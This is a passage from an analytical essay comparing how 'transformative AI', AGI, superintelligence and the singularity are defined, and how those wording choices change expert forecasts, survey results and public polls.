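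Karnofsky compared causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, and he looked for the most extreme outcome even if it was unlikely. In American policy, the most extreme outcomes he had considered were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he asked whether the result could match the most significant developments in history. To answer that, he didn't need to know whether a machine would be conscious or have every human ability.

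He also had a forecasting reason for defining the term by its effect. He put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many possible routes to it, some of which didn't require reproducing most of what a brain does. For example, an AI that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would count if it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did.

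Because this definition leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and for about what people cost.
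- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a surveillance or weapons technology.

The second condition is about ability rather than effect, so a machine that was never switched on could meet the detailed definition but not the original one. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would probably meet the original.

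The year 2016 matters too, because AI could take over most of the work done in that year while most people still had jobs, provided that the jobs were new. Most people in 1800 farmed, and machines now do most of that work, but the farmers' descendants found other jobs. Two centuries of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment, as the IMF (2025) noted in its magazine.

### From a revolution to a growth rate

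Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's organisation, found that most people who read the definition underestimated the change it described. They had heard about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Open Philanthropy published a chart of six measures of human power and well-being, which shows a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

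Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same organisation, replaced the historical comparison with a number in a 2020 report. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* quotes her definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, provided people use it wherever it is profitable. Her example was a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. Her colleague Tom Davidson asked in 2021 whether advanced AI could cause "explosive growth", and set the threshold at 30% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so the two thresholds are nearly the same.

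*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed three levels of transformative AI instead of one threshold. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the resulting change is. At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to do so. Electricity meets this condition, because removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that a great many people would probably die.

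| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Irreversible, mainly in one area such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Irreversible, and affects most important parts of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative AI | Also large enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | Agricultural and industrial revolutions |

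"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" uses "transformative AI" for its middle level, a much smaller change than Karnofsky meant by the term. His meaning matches the paper's top level, "radically transformative AI". An AI as important as electricity would meet the paper's definition of "transformative AI" but fall well short of his. There was some reason to split the term, because people already used it inconsistently. One definition from 2018 even excluded superintelligence, while consultants were writing that AI was already "transforming" finance. The middle level also gave researchers who thought the top level was centuries away something they were willing to discuss. But readers who see "transformative AI" now have to find out which definition the writer is using.

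Economists have since adopted the term. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, proposed a research programme on the effects of such AI, including those on growth, innovation, the distribution of income, geopolitics and well-being. According to *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* (2026), the volume they produced in 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research defines transformative AI by productivity growth at least five times as fast as before. If productivity had been growing by 1% a year, 5% would be enough, and it would double in 14 years instead of 70. Cotra's definition uses a multiple twice as large and applies it to total output rather than productivity, which is output for a given amount of input.

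### How large a change is "comparable"?

We can check Karnofsky's comparison against the growth estimates by Robin Hanson that Bostrom cites in *Superintelligence*. Dividing each doubling time by the next gives the size of the two past accelerations. Applying each of these to the industrial growth rate shows how fast growth would be after a third acceleration of the same size.

| Economy | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous economy |
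|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next, if the smaller speed-up recurs | 16 days | 144 times |
| Next, if the larger speed-up recurs | 9 days | 246 times |

If world output doubled every 16 days for a year, it would multiply by about eight million, which is a good reason not to treat the figure as a forecast. Two past transitions are also very little evidence for an extrapolation. The 6.3-year doubling time is the pace of Hanson's industrial mode once it has fully taken over, a pace the world economy has not yet reached.

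If the economy grows 3% a year, roughly the actual rate, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years, and after a decade the economy is nearly 14 times as large instead of 1.3 times. No technology has come close to causing 30% growth. Even with steam engines, electricity and computers, trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*.

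Even so, 30% growth is a much smaller change than the revolutions it is supposed to match. Output would double about nine times as fast as it does now, whereas Hanson estimates that it doubled 144 times as fast after the industrial revolution as before. Replacing his industrial doubling time of 6.3 years with the actual 23 years still gives a speed-up of about 39 times. For AI to match even that smaller speed-up, world output would have to double roughly every seven months. So someone could accept that AI will cause 30% growth and still deny, on Hanson's figures, that it will match the industrial revolution.

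### Accelerating change without the curves

Karnofsky's definition requires far less than the seven claims that people combined in "singularity". The versions based on growth also require great speed.

| Claim | Karnofsky's original definition | Definitions based on growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greater-than-human intelligence | No | No |
| 2. Self-improvement | No | No |
| 3. Great speed | A very large change, not necessarily a fast one | Yes, and it is the test |
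| 4. Unpredictability | No | No |
| 5. Human–machine merger | No | No |
| 6. Abundance | No | Much more output, whoever receives it |
| 7. A date | No | No |

The rise of farming took thousands of years, so a change comparable to it could in principle be slow. Cotra and the economists ruled this out by defining transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow several times faster, regardless of how it does so or what kind of mind it has. This is close to the oldest of the three senses of "singularity", accelerating change, which AI risk researchers had tried to abandon along with Kurzweil's curves.

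Kurzweil expects the rate of progress to rise continuously, while Karnofsky's model has two abrupt changes with a long stretch between them. A more important difference is in the evidence. Bostrom defines superintelligence by ability, so he could easily set growth curves aside. Cotra's definition would lose its meaning without growth figures, but she doesn't have to predict transformative AI by extrapolating those figures.

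Karnofsky looked for trends that might help him predict transformative AI but concluded that there was "little to go on". He relied mostly on long discussions with three AI researchers about which technical problems remained. One of them was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky used history only for the weaker argument that, after two such transitions in the past 10,000 years, nobody should dismiss a third as unprecedented. "Transformative AI" therefore describes a similar outcome to "accelerating change", but its users have mostly given other reasons for expecting it.

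Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that Bostrom avoided relying on growth curves. He took his dates from surveys of experts, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of them had absorbed the singularity movement's assumptions. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's arguments that superintelligence is possible, because he didn't base those on polls or growth curves. One of them, for example, is that electronic components are much faster than neurons.

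### What the comparison with past revolutions adds

Defining transformative AI by comparison with past revolutions raises disputes about what caused those revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever produced change on that scale. Historians disagree even about how much of the industrial revolution to credit to the steam engine. To meet Karnofsky's definition, AI would therefore have to do something that perhaps no technology has done alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone respond that AI may be less like a single invention than like a method that produces a group of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. That is reasonable, but assigning credit would still be a problem. If growth rose tenfold after both AI and energy had become much cheaper, economists could argue for decades about whether AI had caused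 it.

Output became the usual measure because economists can compare it across centuries, but it leaves out some of what Karnofsky cared about. His third condition includes surveillance technology, which could give a government permanent control over its people without making anyone richer. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* objects that Cotra's definition plays down effects other than growth, including human extinction. Cotra had acknowledged in a footnote that AI could be transformative without raising growth as much as her definition requires.

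A complete transformation could also happen during slow growth. An economy that grows by 1% a year for 150 years ends up only about four and a half times as large, but by then machines might be making all the important decisions. Conversely, output could grow explosively while most of the income went to the owners of computers.

Because transformative AI is defined by comparison with past revolutions, it is also hard to recognise when it arrives. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that people may be able to judge whether AI is transformative only after it has spread through the economy, which makes the term less suitable for regulation. In the industrial revolution, productivity rose slowly at first. The lasting change was that people had found better ways to invent things, but most of the benefits came later.

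Open Philanthropy distinguishes between when a transformation becomes nearly certain and when it happens. It suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most were still to come. AI might likewise "lock in" a transformation within a few decades, and the transformation itself would come later. This distinction makes sense of early forecasts, but nobody in 1810 could have confirmed that the outcome was certain, and people living through an AI transition might not be able to either.

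Cotra's virtual professional is much easier to recognise, because an employer could give it a month of remote work and check the results. But like other versions of "transformative AI" that people can test in advance, it describes a level of ability more than an effect. It is close to OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI, without the physical work.

### A system or a state of the world

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, finds the term confusing because people sometimes use "TAI" for a particular AI system and sometimes for a general state of the world, according to a comment reproduced in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*. He is also wary of language that suggests a single, identifiable threshold where the risks from AI become catastrophic.

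The first complaint matters for forecasts because "transformative AI by 2036" could mean that a laboratory will have the software by then, or that the world economy will already have changed. Those two events could be decades apart. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, uses examples such as electricity and the digital computer to argue that general-purpose technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics very gradually, because many obstacles slow their spread.

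Nobody appears to have answered his comment directly, but some definitions avoid the confusion. Karnofsky identifies a system by the change it causes, and confusion arises when people say "after TAI" to mean after the change rather than after the system is built. A definition by the research group Epoch, which *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes, is clearer because it requires the AI to be capable of such a change "if deployed widely". Transformative AI then arrives when the software exists, even if few people use it. However, applying this definition requires judging what would happen if the software were widely used, which is usually what people disagree about.

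In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra said that the term covers "either one system or a collection of systems". Many narrow programs can therefore qualify together, but this leaves unclear whether the term refers to the programs or to the world they produce.

Karnofsky has answered a related complaint, that the definition is too vague for forecasting. A reader pointed out that, by the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, growing more than it had in the eighty years from 1760 to 1840. By that measure, the computer age might already count as a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague but said he hadn't seen a better way to indicate something important.

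He could have given a stronger reply. Economic historians single out the industrial revolution because it began sustained, accelerating growth, not because output grew especially fast in those eighty years. A comparable transition would therefore have to change the growth rate. This requirement excludes 1940 to 1965 if growth in those years continued an earlier acceleration, but it also makes the definition depend even more on acceleration.

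Garfinkel's worry about thresholds is harder to answer. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels help a little, because they let AI count as transformative in one area long before it changes everything. "Advanced AI", one of the terms Garfinkel prefers, suggests no threshold, but anyone who uses it has to explain what counts as advanced. Garfinkel also needs a name in his chapter for the extreme case, in which AI ultimately replaces human labour, and he calls such AI a "revolutionary technology".

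### Two revolutions or five waves

Whether AI looks likely to be transformative depends partly on how people divide up the past. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a list of five technological transformations since 1770, from coal to computers and telecommunications, the first two of which make up the industrial revolution. People who think in terms of these waves will probably expect AI to be the sixth, about as important as electricity, while those who see only two great breaks, farming and industry, will ask whether AI could be the third. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts a continuation of past technological revolutions with "a genuine singularity". Karnofsky's definition falls between the two, because it describes a break in history that has precedents.

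Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements of this sort are mostly philosophical. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. In their view the two camps differ on three questions:

1. Can people build an intelligence that isn't biological, and would they recognise it?
2. How far back should people look for patterns, and how far ahead can they sensibly predict?
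3. Will innovation speed up, hold steady or slow down?

For the third question, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations, *I*, with the growth of bottlenecks, *B*, the problems that hold innovation back. If *B* is greater, progress stagnates. If the two are equal, progress continues steadily. If *I* is greater, each innovation makes the next one easier, and they call the result "Singularity". A sustained tenfold acceleration would belong in this third category, so someone who expects transformative AI in Cotra's sense also expects what Fisher and Severini call a singularity.

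Fisher and Severini are right that both believers and sceptics have relied too heavily on curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a sceptic, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and estimated that it would level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in an inevitable transformation can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments will race to get there first if they expect it.

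But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say the answers to their three questions can't be proved scientifically. Events refuted both Adams and Modis, and some of the evidence Fisher and Severini cite can be measured. One study found that research productivity, the progress each researcher contributes, halves about every 13 years. To keep innovation steady, total research effort would have to grow by about 5.5% a year. The number of human scientists can't grow that fast forever. Effort could grow much faster if AI can do research, and whether it can is more a question about machines than about the philosophy of history.

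The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI that learns mainly from what humans do will not outperform them. This has turned out to be wrong in mathematics, since AI has proved conjectures that no person had proved. Bottlenecks remain a better reason for scepticism in medicine, where a clinical trial can take years however good the idea behind it is.

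## Cases, forecasts and polls in which the terms give different answers

Because of bottlenecks of this kind, AGI could exist for decades before it changed the economy. Six imagined futures show other ways in which the terms give different answers.

### Six imagined futures

In the table, "AGI" means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "transformative AI" has Karnofsky's meaning.

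| What happens | Singularity (Vinge) | Singularity (Kurzweil) | Superintelligence (Bostrom) | AGI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people far outthink everyone else, while machines stay below the human level | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| AI takes over all remote work gradually, over 40 years | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| AI outdoes every mathematician but fails at ordinary physical tasks | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | No |
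| Many narrow programs together replace most labour | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Engineers build a system far better than people at everything, and nobody ever uses it | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| AI ends humanity before output grows | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

**Enhanced people.** Two of Vinge's four routes to the singularity involve enhancing people. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't specify what an intellect has to be made of, so enhanced people could qualify. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. Brain implants that do most of a person's thinking would fit that description, but better genes would not, because they leave people entirely biological. Since AGI refers only to machines, a forecaster who watched only for AGI could miss a singularity brought about by enhanced people.

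**Remote work.** Suppose an AI does every remote job about as well as a person and more cheaply. It would count as AGI under most definitions, though not necessarily under OpenAI's, which includes physical work. It would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense or bring about Vinge's singularity, because it is not smarter than people.

Whether it is transformative depends on how one measures the change. If the world economy ended up ten times as large after 40 years as it would have been with 3% annual growth, it would have grown by about 9% a year. That is far below the 30% some economists require, but a tenfold gain within one working life might well be comparable to the industrial revolution. The date of the change depends on the reason for the delay. If the software could do everything in the first year and employers were slow to adopt it, a definition based on what AI could do "if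 deployed widely" would date the change to that year. If the software itself improved slowly, no year would stand out. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan extends his earlier argument against AGI as a milestone to self-improving AI.

**Many narrow programs**, similar to Drexler's AI services, could together do nearly everything even though none of them is general. If a company put them behind one interface that passed each request to the right program, its customers would see a single system. Most definitions of AGI don't settle whether it counts as one. Bostrom would allow a loosely connected collection to be superintelligent, but only if it vastly outperformed every existing organisation. To replace workers, it would only have to do their jobs more cheaply.

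Suppose people build a machine with superhuman intelligence but never use it. It is still a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which concerns ability. Most definitions of AGI also concern ability, but the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only commercially available systems. Vinge expected the human era to end soon after people created superhuman intelligence, but here they would have created it without ending that era. Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI requires an effect, so the machine would not qualify. It could qualify under his more detailed definition, part of which requires only an ability.

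**Extinction.** The AI that causes extinction might be a superintelligence or a program that can only design viruses, so three of the answers depend on details that the case leaves out. Extinction meets Karnofsky's definition, which includes changes more significant than the industrial revolution. It would not count under definitions based on growth, because growth would not reach 30%.

### The mathematician who can't do the laundry

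The mathematical case is close to the real state of AI in late 2026. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

The same kind of model is much worse at housework. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting parts on a conveyor and walking, which every model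 did perfectly. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

These results are for general language models in a simulation, and they depend on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive the joints themselves but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, adds that language models are slow to think between commands, though its author suspects this can be overcome.

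Robots trained for particular jobs do better. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday tests admits that he "wildly underestimated" the robots. They learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, after people had guided them through such tasks hundreds of times by remote control. He had thought both tasks would require a sense of touch. The claim that AI fails at ordinary physical tasks is therefore truer of any one general model than of AI as a whole, and it may not stay true of general models for long. Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how, in September 2026, an earlier version of Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth try.

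A machine that excelled only at mathematics would not be AGI. Existing models can also write software, pass professional exams and hold a conversation, so the case for calling them AGI is much stronger, and their inability to do laundry counts against it only if the definition includes physical work. Bostrom was willing to call a machine superintelligent even if it couldn't dance a mazurka. An inability to cook, nurse or wire a house is harder to overlook, since those jobs matter economically, but his definition refers to "cognitive performance" and he never says whether loading a washing machine is a cognitive task.

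### 2047 or 2116?

The clearest evidence that wording changes forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them, roughly 15%, responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. Each respondent received one of them at random.

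One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which many writers expand as "human-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other question, which 774 people answered, was about the *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

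Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

The order makes no sense if people took the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found the same order among the 352 researchers in the first round, and it has persisted.

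| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those who answered the labour question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. The labour question also came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon may be more cautious than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. The 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues adds that people may think of physical work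 when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may answer about adoption despite the instructions.

Careless drafting is an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer. But nobody has separated the possible causes. Researchers would need to change one feature of the survey at a time, for instance by asking about HLMI after the questions on surgeons and truck drivers.

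The way a question is asked can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Some respondents gave years for set probabilities, and others gave probabilities for set years. The first group's forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made a larger difference, raising the combined forecast from 24 years to 93.

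News reports usually give only the HLMI date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the two questions as versions of one and gave them equal weight. By his analysis, as quoted in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert thought it 20% likely that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. He also combined individual answers differently, so pooling the questions doesn't account for all of the difference from the usual headline date. Pooling is sensible if the answers differ only because of wording, but not if respondents had two different things in mind, because the pooled date would then describe neither.

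The survey also asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways, each assuming that HLMI already existed. Respondents rated an argument that AI research by AI could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability was 20% for a dramatic speed-up in global technology within two years of HLMI, and 10% for AI vastly better than humans at all professions in the same period. These answers can be consistent, because the time limits differ and faster technology doesn't require such capable AI. But a journalist could cite the first answer to report that researchers think an intelligence explosion is as likely as not, or the other two to report that they think it improbable.

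The survey is now three years old, and some of its forecasts have already proved wrong. In 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and 17 years to install the wiring in a new house. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, took three years. Respondents also most often named computing and mathematics as the occupations that machines would take over last. They were wrong to expect wiring before mathematics, which matters because a forecast about "every task" depends entirely on the slowest one. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in late 2025 it described the results as "coming soon".

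### One abbreviation, several standards

Later surveys that report a date for "HLMI" may define the term differently. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) used an older standard, under which a machine must be able to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required a machine to be able to do every *or almost every* task that people can do now. In *AI Impacts Survey*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called AI Impacts' version "a very high bar" because it covers all tasks, including physical ones, and requires the machine to do them both better and more cheaply than people.

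The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses the abbreviation for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it reports that participants in its forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030. That is 17 years earlier than AI Impacts' 2047, but the gap doesn't measure how far experts brought their forecasts forward. The definition no longer includes physical work such as plumbing, the participants are different, and the field had changed a great deal since 2023. The two numbers don't show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

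Short-term results also don't show whose long-term forecast is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow from it.

### Weaker and stronger AGI

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions for two kinds of AGI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. For the stronger kind, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, get high marks on exam questions from many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble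 a complicated model car.

The stronger Metaculus question requires a system to assemble a model car, so a language model that proves famous conjectures could pass every written part of the test and still fail. The weaker question may stay unresolved even after a leading model could pass, because nobody may bother to have one learn a 1984 video game under the required conditions. A "Metaculus date for AGI" means little unless the person quoting it says which question it answers.

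When the Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) in April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human. A footnote in the institute's article instead sets the threshold at outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed 95% of lawyers, accountants and other such professionals, but not the best of them, could meet the main definition but not the footnote's.

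The article gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The question was also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so the forecasts concern the panel's opinions as well as machines. That agreement could come late if the panel argued about the definition.

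The same experts were also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. They gave a 24% chance to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level above it, where the example is the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Their chance of AGI by 2039 was only about 20%, a quarter of the 80%. The comparison is rough because the importance figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to match the agricultural revolution in importance without meeting this definition of AGI. A report on the panel could accurately call transformative AI fairly likely by 2040 or AGI unlikely by then.

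### Milestones without the old names

Some forecasters avoid the disputed terms by describing what an AI company would choose to do.

| Milestone | When AI reaches it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028, in April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, in November 2026 |
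| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, in November 2026 |

The Automated Coder date is the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The other two forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the forecasters, had given only a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In his earlier forecast, even Kokotajlo had put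 the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

In April he expected AI to replace the company's programmers in 2028, and by November the whole group expected it to replace the researchers in 2027, even though that is the harder job. Because the milestones have explicit definitions, readers can tell that the forecasters changed their minds about AI rather than lowering the standard. The definitions still depend on what a laboratory would prefer if it faced a choice that no company will face. Outsiders would have to judge that preference, probably from surveys of the laboratory's staff and measurements of how fast it works.

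Lifland and colleagues describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI in two ways that set different requirements. One is that it beats top experts at "virtually all tasks", which might include physical tasks such as surgery and bricklaying. The other is that it can "automate all white-collar work", which doesn't require beating top experts, because an employer can automate a job with software that does it as well as ordinary staff. If AI masters intellectual work well before physical work, it could meet the two descriptions years apart.

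Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He uses the group's own milestone, so the disagreement is about AI rather than terms. But he also counts such a system as "superintelligence", while Bostrom's definition excludes a system that can only do AI research. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines: a system with certain abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return, the point where humans drop out of AI research, visible AI takeover, and everybody's death. The unused machine in the earlier table would bring about only the first.

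Definitions can't explain every difference between forecasts. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating 90% of professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks, so it should happen later. But the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the easier one around the middle of the century. The experts answered six months earlier, before METR's report, and their definition includes a limit on cost. Even so, the harder milestone is forecast more than twenty years before the easier one mostly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

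### Does the name change people's opinions?

In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they referred to decision-making systems by different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

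This makes it plausible that calling a spam filter "Super Intelligence" would change what people think of it, but the direction of the change is unclear. Langer and colleagues tested names for ordinary software. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on "singularity", "AGI", "superintelligence" and "transformative AI", which would require people to judge something they have never seen.

Opinion polls are weaker evidence because they differ in more than the term they use. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 about "superhuman AI". It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. A year later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not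 stop it. These results are compatible because people can want slower progress on AI in general and a halt to one kind of it, and the institute's main option let them support a halt without making it permanent. But a campaigner could use the first poll to claim that most Americans want to stop "AI", when the poll was only about "superhuman AI".

Pollsters can also avoid the labels and describe what the AI would do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, asked Americans and Anthropic staff what they expected AI to be able to do by 2030. Among US adults, 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, but only 5% of US workers expected it to do at least 80% of their own current job. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half.

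It would be unfair to summarize the first answer as "four in ten Americans expect superintelligence by 2030" or the second as "hardly anyone expects AGI". Most jobs require AI to do many small things reliably every day, whereas a great discovery requires it to be brilliant only once, in one field. People may also find it easier to believe that AI will replace someone else than that it will replace them.

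Even a precise question can get unreliable answers when people have no experience of its subject. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. When people were asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they were asked to answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Since the answer format alone can change results that much, a pollster who asked about "AGI" one year and "superintelligence" the next couldn't tell whether the public had changed its mind. To measure the effect of the word, the pollster would have to describe the same system to everybody, randomly vary only its name, and keep the answer format fixed.

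## Whether the old idea survives under the new names

An experiment that varied only the name would assume that all the names can refer to the same system. Some critics of AI research think they refer to the same belief. In their view, people who talk about AGI and superintelligence still expect what others used to call the singularity, and changing the words has made the belief look more scientific than it is. Their argument has three premises:

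1. The people and organisations that use the new terms are largely those that used the old one, or their successors.
2. They still make Good's central claim, that machines will improve machines until they leave human intelligence far behind.
3. The old belief deserved its poor reputation.

If all three are true, the new words give a discredited belief a respectable name.

### The same people

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case for the first premise in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they think explain why companies want to build AGI:

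- *Transhumanism* holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- *Extropianism* was the first organised transhumanist movement.
- *Singularitarianism* expects the singularity to help bring about a utopia.
- *Cosmism* wants people to merge with technology, colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- *Rationalism* is the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason.
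- *Effective altruism* tries to do as much good as possible by using evidence and reason.
- *Longtermism* holds that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

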